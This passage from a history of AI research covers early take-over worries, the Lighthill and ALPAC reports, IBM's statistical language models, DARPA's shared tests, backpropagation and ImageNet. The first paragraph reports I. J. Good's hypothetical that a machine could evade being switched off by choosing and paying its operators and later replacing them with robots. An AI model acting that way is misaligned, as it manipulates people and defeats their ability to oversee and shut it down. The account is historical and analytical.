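The experts' own forecasts gave little reason to put off even the question of machine take-over. Michie later sent his questionnaire to 67 British and American computer scientists. By Muehlhauser's account, 27 percent expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer, so more than half expected them by about 2022. McCarthy told a reporter in 1977 that it would take "five to 500 years", which left open the possibility of an early arrival. Good had argued against waiting before the group met. In a 1970 paper that lukeprog quotes,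 he wrote that even a small chance of an ultraintelligent machine would matter enormously, so it was "not too early to entertain the possibility". He wanted an association to discuss the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. He added that switching off the power would not be enough, because the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots.

### The Lighthill report

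The Science Research Council, the main British funder of university science, chose Lighthill to judge AI partly because he held the Lucasian chair of mathematics at Cambridge and had never worked in the field. In his survey, which the council published in 1973, he sorted AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, meaning machines for specific practical jobs. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, for both "bridge" and "building robots", was general-purpose work such as Michie's, which its supporters hoped would connect the other two.

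Lighthill found worthwhile research in A and C, though less than researchers had promised, and thought each would do better alongside the engineers or biologists who shared its problems. He judged that B had failed, and his main technical reason was the combinatorial explosion. A program that chooses among ten actions at each step must consider 1,000 sequences for a three-step plan and 10 billion for a ten-step plan, so success with a few toy blocks on a table is little evidence that a program would succeed in a kitchen. Later that year the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill defended his case against Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory.

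The government then ended support for AI research at all but two British universities, according to histories that Muehlhauser draws on. Michie's own funding suffered badly. Lighthill was largely right about the programs of 1972. His doubts about general-purpose machines have proved less accurate, though overcoming them took about forty years and a different technique.

Lighthill's warning that AI was oversold cost laboratories their grants within a year or two, while the Serbelloni list of dangers changed nothing. Lighthill was advising a council that had to decide what to fund, and it saved money by following his advice. The Serbelloni group reported to a foundation that had no such decision to make, and the group would have had to restrain its own members. The charge of overselling also weakened the case for worrying about danger, because a robot that would never work posed no threat.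 Michie had to persuade the council that his machines would succeed and be useful, so it was a bad time for him to talk about megalomaniacs.

### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Joseph Weizenbaum's objection applied whether or not machines became intelligent. He was a professor of computing at MIT, where in the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning the user's sentences into questions. He was appalled that people confided in a program that understood nothing, and that some psychiatrists hoped to use such programs for treatment. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to do some tasks even if they can, because those tasks call for respect and understanding that come only from living a human life. His examples included psychotherapy and the work of a judge. He reported that McCarthy had once asked him what judges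 know that we cannot tell a computer.

Gregory had used the example of a machine judge in a 1971 paper that Michie circulated before the Serbelloni meeting. He argued that the question was a moral one and could not be settled by measuring outcomes. Weizenbaum put a similar view more harshly. He accused his colleagues of failing to ask what their work did to people, and called them the "artificial intelligentsia", a phrase Louis Fein had used as the title of a 1964 article in IEEE Spectrum.

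McCarthy and Michie answered Weizenbaum's book in print the same year. McCarthy titled his review "An Unreasonable Book" and called the work "moralistic and incoherent". Michie, who had included an earlier paper of Weizenbaum's among the readings for the Serbelloni meeting, wrote that scientists who believed in reason would react against Weizenbaum's "demagogy". Yet, as Powell points out, the two sides shared several worries. Weizenbaum complained in the book about large programs that nobody understands any longer, and the list that Michie and McCarthy's group had drawn up at Serbelloni, on Lake Como, four years earlier included loss of control over such systems.

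## Statistical language models at IBM and the Pentagon's shared tests, 1966–1993

Seven years before the Lighthill report, an American committee did similar damage to machine translation research. The Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had funded work on computer translation, mostly from Russian, for about a decade and wanted advice on what to do next. In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences appointed a committee to advise them under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Telephone Laboratories who had supervised the team that invented the transistor. Both the committee and its report became known by the initials ALPAC.

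### Pierce's two attacks

ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found no shortage of translators for machines to relieve. The government's main translation service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. Machine translation was also more expensive. The Air Force's system produced rough English that people had to correct, at a cost of $36 per thousand words of Russian, while the translation service charged $16 per thousand words of English. Physics readers' comprehension was 29 percent lower with the uncorrected output than with a human translation. The committee printed samples from an article on space biology, including one in which guinea pigs had become "maritime piglets". In another, a list of seeds included "onion/bow", because Russian uses the same word for both and the program could not determine which was meant.

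The committee put the government's spending on machine translation research at about $20 million. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks $12–13 million is more accurate, since the total seems to include much computer equipment and even the committee's own $59,000. He also thinks the committee was unfair to compare the output of 1964 with sentences from a 1954 demonstration, which read better, because the 1954 program had to handle only a small set of prepared sentences. Still, he agrees that the translations were poor and did not justify the money.

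Government funding for machine translation in the United States largely stopped for about twenty years. The ALPAC report was not the only cause, since Georgetown University's project, which it criticized by name, had received no funding after 1963. A few other projects survived, including one at the University of Texas that continued until 1975. Pierce wanted research on language to continue, and asked for $2.5 to $3 million a year for computational linguistics as a science. He wanted the work done on a fairly large scale because "miniature models of language have proved seriously deceptive in the past".

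Pierce's second attack was a two-page letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", which the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America published in 1969. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote of the field's fund-raising. He complained that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it, so the work was "an experience, not an experiment". His scientific objection was that people follow speech in a noisy room by guessing most of it from what they know, so a machine that could type whatever anyone said would need a native speaker's intelligence and command of English.

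Furui (2015) writes in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an article named after the letter, that Bell Laboratories stopped speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT revived it. In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the man who led IBM's speech group, the linguist Mark Liberman judged that most other American companies and universities either kept to very small problems, such as recognizing single words from one known speaker, or stayed out of the field.

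### Why IBM paid for speech recognition

IBM entered the field at this low point. Jelinek told an audience in 2009, in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, that the company feared computers would soon be powerful enough for every purpose and customers would stop buying better ones. Somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a great many computing cycles. A task force studied the idea in 1971, and the group started early the next year. Jelinek told this story to entertain, nearly forty years later, and he was not at IBM when the task force met. But one of its members, the computer designer John Cocke, later advised Jelinek's group, so Jelinek was well placed to hear what had happened.

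Frederick Jelinek, who taught information theory at Cornell University, had not arranged any work for the summer of 1972, so he telephoned a friend at IBM. He was running the company's speech group before the summer ended. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in 1948, is the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable channels. By 1972 it was out of favor among people who studied language. Noam Chomsky had argued in 1957 that "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" and the same five words in reverse had presumably never occurred in English, so a statistical model would reject both equally, although only the first is grammatical.

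### From sound to sentence

IBM's recognizer first turned a recording into a string of symbols, one for each hundredth of a second, from an alphabet of 200 typical sounds. Call this string A, and call any sentence the speaker might have said W. The machine has to find the W with the highest probability given A, written P(W|A). Nobody can estimate that directly, because no two recordings are alike, but a standard rule of probability turns it around:

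P(W|A) = P(A|W) × P(W) / P(A)

P(A) is the same for every candidate sentence, so the machine can leave it out and look for the W that maximizes P(A|W) × P(W). Jelinek's group used what they called an acoustic model to estimate P(A|W), how likely a sentence is to produce these sounds, and a language model to estimate P(W), how likely anyone is to say that sentence. This follows the noisy-channel model from information theory, in which the speaker's words go in, a garbled signal comes out, and the receiver works out the most likely original.

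Suppose that a manager dictates "Please send the mail" and slurs the last word. (These figures are invented, and real ones are far smaller.)

| Candidate | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send the mail | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| Please send the nail | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.00004 |

The recording sounds a little more like "nail", but the odds favor "mail" by 150 to 1. Pierce was right that listeners guess, and the language model let a machine guess crudely without a native speaker's intelligence.

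The group used hidden Markov models for the acoustic model. These represent each word as a chain of states that correspond roughly to its successive sounds. Every hundredth of a second, the model either stays in its current state or moves on, and it produces one of the 200 symbols, with all probabilities estimated from recordings. Because the model can stay in one state for a while, the same chain can fit a word spoken slowly or quickly.

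The language model was harder to build. At first the group avoided the problem by using an artificial grammar with known probabilities, which generated sentences such as "Some matters rejected the radio during the capitol." Around 1978 the group moved to IBM's internal correspondence, with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. One of the linguists on loan to the group had offered to "just make a little grammar", but never did. Cocke suggested predicting each word from the two before it.

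A trigram is a sequence of three words, and estimating its probability mostly involves counting. If "of the" occurs 2,000 times in the training text and "of the company" occurs 60 times, the estimated probability of "company" after "of the" is 60/2,000, or 0.03. But most trigrams never occur in the training text, since a vocabulary of 5,000 words can form 125 billion of them. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, so a single estimate of zero would rule out a sentence that someone had really said.

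The remedy is smoothing, which mixes the trigram estimate with estimates from shorter sequences:

P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) = λ₃ f(w₃ | w₁, w₂) + λ₂ f(w₃ | w₂) + λ₁ f(w₃)

Here f is a frequency in the training text, and the weights λ sum to 1. Suppose the text never contains "quarterly sales memo", but "memo" follows "sales" 2 percent of the time and makes up 0.1 percent of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the estimate is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0061, which is small but usable. The weights have to be chosen using text left out of the counting, because putting all the weight on trigrams would fit the counted text best.

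Smoothing also weakens Chomsky's argument, because a model that gives new sentences some probability need not give them all the same amount. Liberman cites Fernando Pereira's 2000 work as showing that the argument fails against statistical models in general. Chomsky had a better point about the distance between related words. In "The letters from the lawyer were late", a trigram model predicts the verb from only the two preceding words, "the lawyer", and will tend to prefer "was" instead of "were".

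### Perplexity

To compare language models, Jelinek's group at IBM needed to measure how hard a text was to predict. Other researchers at the time counted how many words their grammar allowed at each point, but that treats a likely word and a very unlikely one as equal. The IBM group's measure, which it named perplexity, uses the probability the model gives each word. Suppose a model gives the three words of a short text probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, the cube root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. This means that the text was as hard for the model to predict, on average, as if each word had been drawn from four equally likely words.

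The negative logarithm used to train today's language models gives the same result. In base 2, the three errors are 2, 1 and 3, which average 2, and 2² = 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so researchers could test a change to the language model on plain text, without anyone speaking to the machine.

By 1984 the group had built the nearly real-time system it had promised management. The system, called Tangora after a champion typist, needed training on each user's voice, and the user had to pause between words.

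### The Pentagon's speech programme, 1971–1976

Lawrence Roberts, the head of ARPA's computing office, started a speech programme in 1971 against the advice of another committee that Pierce chaired. Roberts wanted a machine that understood 10,000 words from any speaker. His advisers, who included Allen Newell and J. C. R. Licklider, reduced the goal to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. According to the National Research Council, Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and intended to fund the programme for five more.

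Most of the contractors relied on templates and hand-written rules about language. The exception was Dragon, which used only probabilities. Two graduate students, James and Janet Baker, built it at Carnegie Mellon University. Jelinek, who later hired the Bakers, thought Dragon was clearly the best system, but the National Research Council gives first place to Harpy, another Carnegie Mellon system, which borrowed from Dragon and may have exceeded the programme's targets.

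Nobody could settle whether the programme had met its goals. The agency and its contractors had not worked out the details of the tests at the outset, and they argued over how to interpret the results. Some of the agency's own managers believed the programme had failed, and it ended without the second five years. Licklider thought it had met its main objectives but had not produced a striking enough machine. If he was right, an agreed test might not have saved the programme, but it would have given supporters a numerical result to cite.

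### The common task method

In 1986, Charles Wayne started a new speech programme at the agency, by then called DARPA, and organized it around what became known as the common task method. Every group received the same training recordings, with transcripts. At regular intervals, DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards gave them new recordings, and a program scored each group's output by the same formula. Jelinek's group had long compared its own methods on fixed data, and Wayne turned this practice into a contest among laboratories. Bill Highleyman had already set out many of the method's principles in a 1959 thesis on reading handwritten characters, and he mailed his data to other researchers (Freiesleben and Zezulka, *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2026).

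In Liberman's view, the method was a direct reply to Pierce. Because the test used unfamiliar recordings and a fixed scoring formula, no one could pass off a carefully chosen demonstration as progress. If two systems differed in only one part, the difference in their scores showed how much that part contributed, which made the work an experiment. At first DARPA mainly wanted to reassure skeptics, and researchers complained that so much testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

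The shared tests also helped sustain funding. Error rates fell gradually, and program managers could cite the improvement to justify another year's budget even without a popular product. DARPA extended the method to document search, summarization and translation, and supported this research for decades. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) reports senior language researchers' memories of an earlier period of "patient money," when DARPA grants required no deliverables and people judged a program by how much it astonished them. That approach worked while the field was small enough for everyone to know each other.

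The shared tests also changed how people worked. A newcomer no longer needed to collect expensive recordings or invent a problem. *More than Marketing?* (2024) reports that frequent measurement also let researchers make a small change, keep it if the score rose, and try again. Since everyone could see who had won, the best techniques spread quickly, including to groups in Britain and France. Freiesleben and Zezulka credit the method with helping to move AI from symbolic programs to machine learning. The format probably favored learning from the start, because programs that learned from examples could use the training data directly, while teams that wrote rules by hand got less out of it.

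### Did shared tests narrow research?

Critics inside the field thought this success had drawbacks. The National Research Council warned in 1999 that the quick spread of winning techniques might have reduced the range of approaches. Kenneth Church, who had helped lead the revival of statistical methods, came to regret how complete it was. In *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (2011), he wrote that he and his allies had wanted "a seat at the table", and now there was little room for anyone else. Church also denied that the tests had fully answered Pierce, who had objected to scores as well as demonstrations, because accuracy in the laboratory is weak evidence that a product will be useful. Pierce would also have asked what anyone had learned about language.

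Bernard Koch and David Peterson give a reason to expect shared tests to narrow research. In a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), they argue that when only record scores earn prestige, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods". This seems true of most researchers most of the time. But a shared test also lets an unfashionable method win, because the score does not depend on the judges' opinion of the method. Neural networks benefited from this in the ImageNet contest of 2012. The tests did discourage work whose value no existing score could show. Church thought the field might return to grammar and logic in the 2010s, but it became even more statistical.

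### The larger boom in expert systems

Most AI funding in the 1980s went to other approaches. Expert systems, the rule-based programs whose failure brought on the second AI winter, had grown out of research at Stanford University. One early system, MYCIN, diagnosed blood infections using rules its builders had taken from physicians. Companies hoped to preserve their skilled employees' knowledge in the same way before those employees retired. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers designed for logical reasoning. The project alarmed American officials and strengthened the case for an American program.

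DARPA announced its Strategic Computing program in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. The speech program of the 1970s had cost about $15 million in total. DARPA promised the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, the Army a self-driving vehicle, and the Navy a system for managing air battles. Federal spending on AI, including this program, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

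The boom ended for several reasons. Cheaper workstations undercut the special machines that expert systems ran on. Many of the systems also proved to be what John McCarthy called brittle, because a small change in knowledge or practice could make their rules obsolete. Strategic Computing's contractors struggled to meet its highly publicized milestones, partly because the program required fundamental advances that nobody could schedule. Japan's Fifth Generation project quietly dropped its original goals. Even so, the National Research Council cites estimates that more than 12,000 stand-alone expert systems were in use in the late 1990s.

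The statistical researchers also benefited from Strategic Computing, under which DARPA resumed funding speech research in 1984. But they had promised less than researchers building a self-driving vehicle, who missed their milestone if it could not yet drive itself. Speech researchers could meet theirs by reducing a recognizer's errors from the year before. Church recalls that the AI winter of 1987–93 made people receptive to modest methods with reliable results.

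### Translation and the neural language model of 2003

In 1987 IBM's group took up machine translation, the problem ALPAC had given up on. Jelinek and his colleague Robert Mercer had discussed new uses for their methods on walks after lunch, and had settled on translation and the stock market. For translation they used the speech formula with different letters. To translate a French sentence F, the machine looks for the English sentence E that makes P(F|E) × P(E) largest, as if the author had thought in English and the words had come out garbled as French. They estimated the first factor from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages. The second factor was a language model like the one for speech, and it could have handled ALPAC's example about seeds, because "peas, onion" is far more likely in English than "peas, bow".

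The group submitted its first results to a conference in 1988, and an anonymous reviewer rejected them, writing that "the crude force of computers is not science". The approach spread anyway, and IBM helped by giving other researchers the parliamentary text in 1989. By 1993 the original group was breaking up. Jelinek left for Johns Hopkins University, while Mercer and Peter Brown joined the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies, where at least ten former members of the speech group eventually worked.

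Trigram models treat every word as unrelated to every other, so a thousand examples of "the meeting on Tuesday" do not help them predict "the meeting on Thursday", and smoothing could not fix this. Yoshua Bengio and three colleagues at the University of Montreal addressed the problem in a 2003 paper, "A Neural Probabilistic Language Model", with a neural network that predicts the next word. The network gives each word its own short list of numbers, random at first. It passes the lists for the last few words through a layer of units and produces a probability for every word in the vocabulary. Back-propagation adjusts the lists along with the network's other weights. Words that appear in similar places, such as "Tuesday" and "Thursday", end up with similar lists, so what the network learns about one carries over to the other.

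On a standard collection of about a million words, this model combined with a trigram model reached a perplexity of 252, while the best model built from counts alone reached 312. On a larger collection of news text, perplexity fell less, from 117 to 109, and training took about three weeks on 40 processors. Counting trigrams in the same text took far less computation, and most builders of speech and translation systems kept using count-based models for several more years.

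## The return of neural networks and the 2012 ImageNet contest

Back-propagation, the procedure that trained Bengio's language model, works out corrections for every layer of a network, which Widrow's and Rosen's groups could not do in the 1960s. It became widely known in 1986, but neural networks struggled to beat other methods for most of the next 25 years. The Toronto group that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 used a type of neural network that was already more than twenty years old.

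### How an error reaches an earlier weight

The smallest network that needs back-propagation is a chain with an input, a middle unit and an output, joined by two weights. Suppose the input is 1, the weights are 0.5 and 2, and each unit passes on what it receives. The middle unit has the value 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the output is 0.5 × 2 = 1. If the correct output is 0 and the error is half the square of the difference, the error is ½ × (1 − 0)² = 0.5.

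The training program needs the slope for each weight, meaning how fast the error rises as that weight rises. It starts at the output and works backwards:

- For the output, the slope is the difference itself, 1 − 0 = 1.
- The second weight multiplies a middle value of 0.5, so its slope is 1 × 0.5 = 0.5.
- The middle unit's value passes through a weight of 2 on its way to the output, so its slope is 1 × 2 = 2.
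- The first weight multiplies an input of 1, so its slope is 2 × 1 = 2.

Researchers in the 1960s had no equivalent of the calculation for the middle unit. The program uses it to find which way that unit's value should move, even though nobody has specified what the value should be. A direct test gives the same answer. Raising the first weight from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the output to 1.02 and the error to 0.5202, and the increase in error is about 2 × 0.01.

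The program then subtracts a small fraction of each slope, say a tenth, from the corresponding weight. The first weight goes from 0.5 to 0.3 and the second from 2 to 1.95. The output is now 0.585, and the error has fallen from 0.5 to about 0.17.

Real networks use units with graded outputs, so each step also multiplies the error signal by the slope of the unit's response. A perceptron's hard threshold has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so multiplying by it would erase the signal before it reached the earlier layers.

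A program could also find the slopes by changing each weight slightly in turn and measuring how the error changes. Hinton describes this as an inefficient way to train a network in slides on the University of Toronto's governing council website. With 60 million weights, the program would have to run the network 60 million times for a single round of corrections. Back-propagation finds all the slopes with about as much computation as two extra runs.

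### Why the 1986 paper spread

Several people discovered backpropagation independently. Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson used a version of it around 1960 to calculate flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki studying rounding errors, described the general form in 1970. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 Harvard thesis on forecasting in the social sciences, and David Parker and Yann LeCun each rediscovered it in the mid-1980s. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, who had worked together at the University of California San Diego, published "Learning representations by back-propagating errors" in Nature in 1986. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* credits them with popularizing the method.

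Part of the reason is that they published in Nature, which psychologists and biologists read. Few of those readers would have come across a Finnish thesis on rounding errors. The San Diego group also showed that middle layers could learn useful features that nobody had programmed. One of its networks learned facts about two families, such as who was whose aunt, and some of its middle units came to represent a person's generation or branch of the family, which was not given in the training examples. Minsky and Papert had guessed in 1969 that adding trainable layers would be fruitless, and this example was a more persuasive reply than the algebra alone.

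American funders supported this revival. Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists $462,011 from the System Development Foundation for 1982 to 1985, and $394,843, shared with James McClelland, from the Office of Naval Research for 1986 and 1987. The Office of Naval Research had also paid for the perceptron. But Hinton left Carnegie Mellon University for Toronto in 1987. He objected to American computer scientists' part in the "Star Wars" missile defense program, according to *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (now CIFAR) had also offered him a fellowship.

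### The digit reader at Bell Laboratories

LeCun spent a year with Hinton in Toronto and joined Bell Laboratories in 1988. He worked on convolutional networks, which are designed for images. Each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image, and the network applies the same weights to every patch. On a 20-by-20-pixel image, a 5-by-5 patch fits in 256 positions. Separate weights for each position would total 6,400, but a convolutional network needs only 25, plus a threshold, to detect one feature everywhere. If it learns to detect a horizontal stroke at the top of the image, it can detect the same stroke at the bottom. Rosenblatt's simplest perceptrons had failed to recognize a shape in a new place.

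The US Postal Service, which wanted to automate the reading of ZIP codes, supplied handwritten digits for training, and Bell Laboratories worked on special neural network chips. Communications of the ACM recounts that the company NCR built the digit reader into its commercial check-reading machines in 1996. At one point the system read more than 10 percent of all checks deposited in the United States, according to the reporter Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, as quoted by Understanding AI.

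These networks failed on larger and more complicated pictures, and by the late 1990s neural networks were out of fashion again. Many researchers moved to support vector machines, which separate two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap on each side. Finding that boundary has a single best answer, whereas training a neural network can give different results depending on its random starting weights. The preference was reasonable, since neural networks did not consistently perform better with the data and computers of the time.

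### What CIFAR paid for

CIFAR, which gets its money from Canadian governments, foundations and private donors, gave Hinton $10,000 in 2003 to write a proposal. The next year it approved a program called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, with Hinton as director. In his list of grants, Hinton puts the program's budget at $2.5 million over five years, and CIFAR renewed it in 2009 for the same amount and length. That is $500,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars, for researchers in several countries. A press account later put the total at about $10 million over ten years, twice Hinton's figure.

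Neural networks had other backers at the time, although the same account also wrongly described CIFAR as almost the only one. Hinton had grants from Canada's science research council and a government research chair worth $1.4 million over seven years. In 1998 the Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, had committed £10 million over ten years to the computational neuroscience unit he founded in London and ran until 2001.

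CIFAR also gave researchers who had few colleagues at home regular contact with one another. The early members included Bengio, LeCun and Andrew Ng, and a summer school began in 2005 with 28 students (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). Ilya Sutskever, one of about ten students in Hinton's laboratory, told Toronto Life, "We were outsiders, but we also felt like we had a rare insight."

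In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train a deep network one layer at a time on unlabeled data before applying back-propagation. The paper brought new attention to networks with many layers, and people began to call work on them "deep learning". The network that won in 2012 did not use this technique, so CIFAR's money helped more by keeping the group together until better hardware arrived than through the program's best-known method. One of the program's workshops, held in Toronto in May 2011, was on using graphics chips for machine learning.

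### Graphics chips

An ordinary processor does its calculations mostly one after another. A graphics processing unit (GPU) contains hundreds of simpler processors that work at the same time, because a video game has to calculate the colors of many parts of the screen at once. A neural network also needs many calculations that don't depend on one another. If a layer of 4,096 units feeds another layer of 4,096, the network performs 16.8 million such multiplications between them. In back-propagation, the calculations for each layer can also run at the same time.

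At first, scientists who wanted to use this power had to write their calculations as instructions for drawing pictures. Nvidia, the leading maker of GPUs, announced a system called CUDA in late 2006 and released it in 2007. With CUDA, programmers could write general programs for the chip in a form of C, a common programming language. Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive, hoped for customers in fields such as weather simulation and oil exploration, and did not have neural networks particularly in mind.

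Investors saw CUDA as a very expensive product with few buyers. Ben Gilbert, who co-hosts a podcast on company histories, said that Nvidia was spending "many billions" on an obscure area of scientific computing. By the end of 2008 its share price had dropped 70 percent, though the financial crisis must account for some of that. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, and directors worried that a corporate raider might buy the company. But Huang kept CUDA going, so it was still available when neural networks became large enough to need it.

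In 2009, Hinton's students used CUDA to train a network to recognize speech, and the results surprised Hinton. He told The New Yorker that he wrote to Nvidia, saying he had just told a thousand researchers to buy its cards and asking for a free one, but Nvidia refused.

### How Fei-Fei Li's group built ImageNet

Fei-Fei Li, who also was not working on neural networks, became an assistant professor at Princeton University in January 2007. As a student she had collected about 9,000 pictures in 101 categories and found that programs tended to recognize objects better with more varied examples. She had also read the vision scientist Irving Biederman's estimate that people recognize about 30,000 kinds of objects. Li decided to collect pictures of everything an ordinary noun could name.

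Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that organizes about 140,000 English words by meaning. Removing verbs, adjectives and abstractions such as "truth" left about 22,000 countable things. The group collected candidate pictures of each one from web searches, and people then had to check that the pictures matched their categories. Li planned to hire Princeton undergraduates to do this, but she and her student Jia Deng calculated that the work would take them more than 18 years.

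Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people around the world do small tasks for small payments, reduced that to about two years. Three people looked at each of the roughly 14 million pictures in the finished collection. Li paid for the work from her research budget and nearly exhausted it. She writes in her memoir that the laboratory spent those years "on the knife-edge of our finances". The 2009 paper on ImageNet also acknowledges research grants from Microsoft and Google, which contributed a little toward the data and later competed for the results.

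A mentor told Li in 2007 that she had taken the idea "way too far". Other colleagues doubted that the programs of the day could make use of so many pictures, and the results of the contest's first two years supported their doubts. When ImageNet was ready in 2009, the main American conference on computer vision accepted the paper only as a poster, so Li's group presented it beside a printed sheet rather than in a talk.

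To attract interest, Li started an annual contest modeled on DARPA's shared tests for speech, with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. A program could name five categories for each picture, and it made an error if the correct one was not among them. Eleven teams took part in 2010 and fewer in 2011. Support vector machines won both times, and the winning result improved by only a few percentage points. Li began to wonder whether she had lost her bet. But *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) notes that nobody had entered a deep network in either year, so the results were little evidence of what such a network could do with the data.

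### AlexNet

Sutskever believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and ImageNet was the largest labeled collection of pictures available. In 2011 he persuaded a fellow student, Alex Krizhevsky, to train a network on it. Krizhevsky was unusually good at making code run fast on GPUs. He had already written CUDA software for convolutional networks and used it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures. Hsu (2025), in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, reports that Krizhevsky trained the network on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. Hinton, who supervised, later joked that Sutskever had the idea, Krizhevsky "made it work", and he himself got the Nobel Prize.

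The network, later named AlexNet, had eight layers of weights, five of them convolutional. The other three connected each unit to every unit in the previous layer, and the last of them gave a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet had about 60 million parameters, a thousand times as many as a seven-layer network that LeCun had described in 1998, but the two designs were otherwise much alike.

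One of two changes that made such a large network easier to train was a different kind of unit. Older units had an S-shaped response whose slope is never more than 0.25. Seven such slopes multiplied together are at most about 0.00006, so very little of the error signal reached the first layer unless large weights made up for the loss. AlexNet's units output zero if the sum they received was negative, and otherwise output the sum itself. An active unit therefore has a slope of exactly 1, which passes the error signal through undiminished.

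The other change was meant to keep the network from memorizing its training pictures. With 60 million parameters and 1.2 million pictures, it could have done so without learning anything general. Krizhevsky varied the pictures by cropping and mirroring them. In two of the three fully connected layers, the program also switched off a random half of the units each time it showed the network a picture, a technique called dropout. This kept each unit from depending on any other particular unit being active.

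Training took five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, which were sold to gamers for about $500 each. The network went through the full set of pictures roughly 90 times, at about 200 pictures a second. Understanding AI estimates that the cards were hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. Even if they were only fifty times faster, a six-day run would have taken ten months on an ordinary processor. Krizhevsky spent a year adjusting and retraining the network, which would have been impossible at that speed.

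In 2012, Google researchers got the computing power another way, by training a neural network on 16,000 processors with images from YouTube. Almost any university could afford two gaming cards, but few could have run a system of that size.

### The result and its reception

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) gives the official results. The Toronto team, which called itself SuperVision, had an error rate of 16.4 percent, more than a third lower than the 26.2 percent of the second-place group, from the University of Tokyo. An Oxford group had 27.0 percent. Toronto also led when programs had to locate the object as well as name it, with an error rate of 34.2 percent against Oxford's 50.0. Many accounts give AlexNet's error rate as 15.3 percent, but that figure belongs to a second entry, which the team trained with extra ImageNet pictures, so 16.4 percent is the fair figure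 to compare with Tokyo's.

In 2011, a year before AlexNet's win, Dan Cireşan and others in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland won four image recognition contests with DanNet, a convolutional network that also used GPUs. Hsu points out that those contests used smaller collections of pictures and did not change researchers' minds. Still, DanNet's wins suggest that the approach would soon have succeeded on large collections even without the Toronto group.

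Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012 to a room so full that people had to stand. Li had a baby at home in California and had planned to miss the meeting, but she flew to Italy when she saw the score. Veteran researchers in the audience were not convinced, but LeCun stood up and called the network "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision".

The winning entries of later years, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) lists, soon bore him out.

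| Year | Winner | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Support vector machine | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Support vector machine | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

(The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*.) By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep networks. The Oxford group had also switched, and its network came close behind the winner with an error of 7.3 percent. People called the 2015 winner "superhuman" because it made fewer errors than a trained person, who gets about 5 percent wrong. The word overstates the result, since the test depends partly on telling apart breeds of dog, but the improvement was real. The organizers retired the classification contest after 2017 because it could no longer separate the best systems.

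Hinton, Huang and Li all made considerable sacrifices to continue unpopular projects, but Huang and Li did not foresee what their work would be used for, and Hinton had waited more than twenty years for somebody else to supply the data and the chips. Understanding AI gives them too much credit for foresight by presenting them, roughly, as three visionaries who were right when everybody else was wrong. People also tend to forget the stubborn researchers whose projects came to nothing. The critics were right that neural networks had not worked well on large pictures, but they wrongly assumed that more data and computing power would not change this.

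### An auction by email

In the four years before the contest, Google had supported Hinton's research with three gifts, of $40,000, $22,250 and $22,250. After the contest, companies competed to employ him, as Metz described in a 2021 article for Wired. The Chinese internet company Baidu offered about $12 million to hire Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever. Hinton suspected that they could get more, so in November 2012 the three of them set up DNNresearch, a company with no product and no plans for one, in order to have something to sell.

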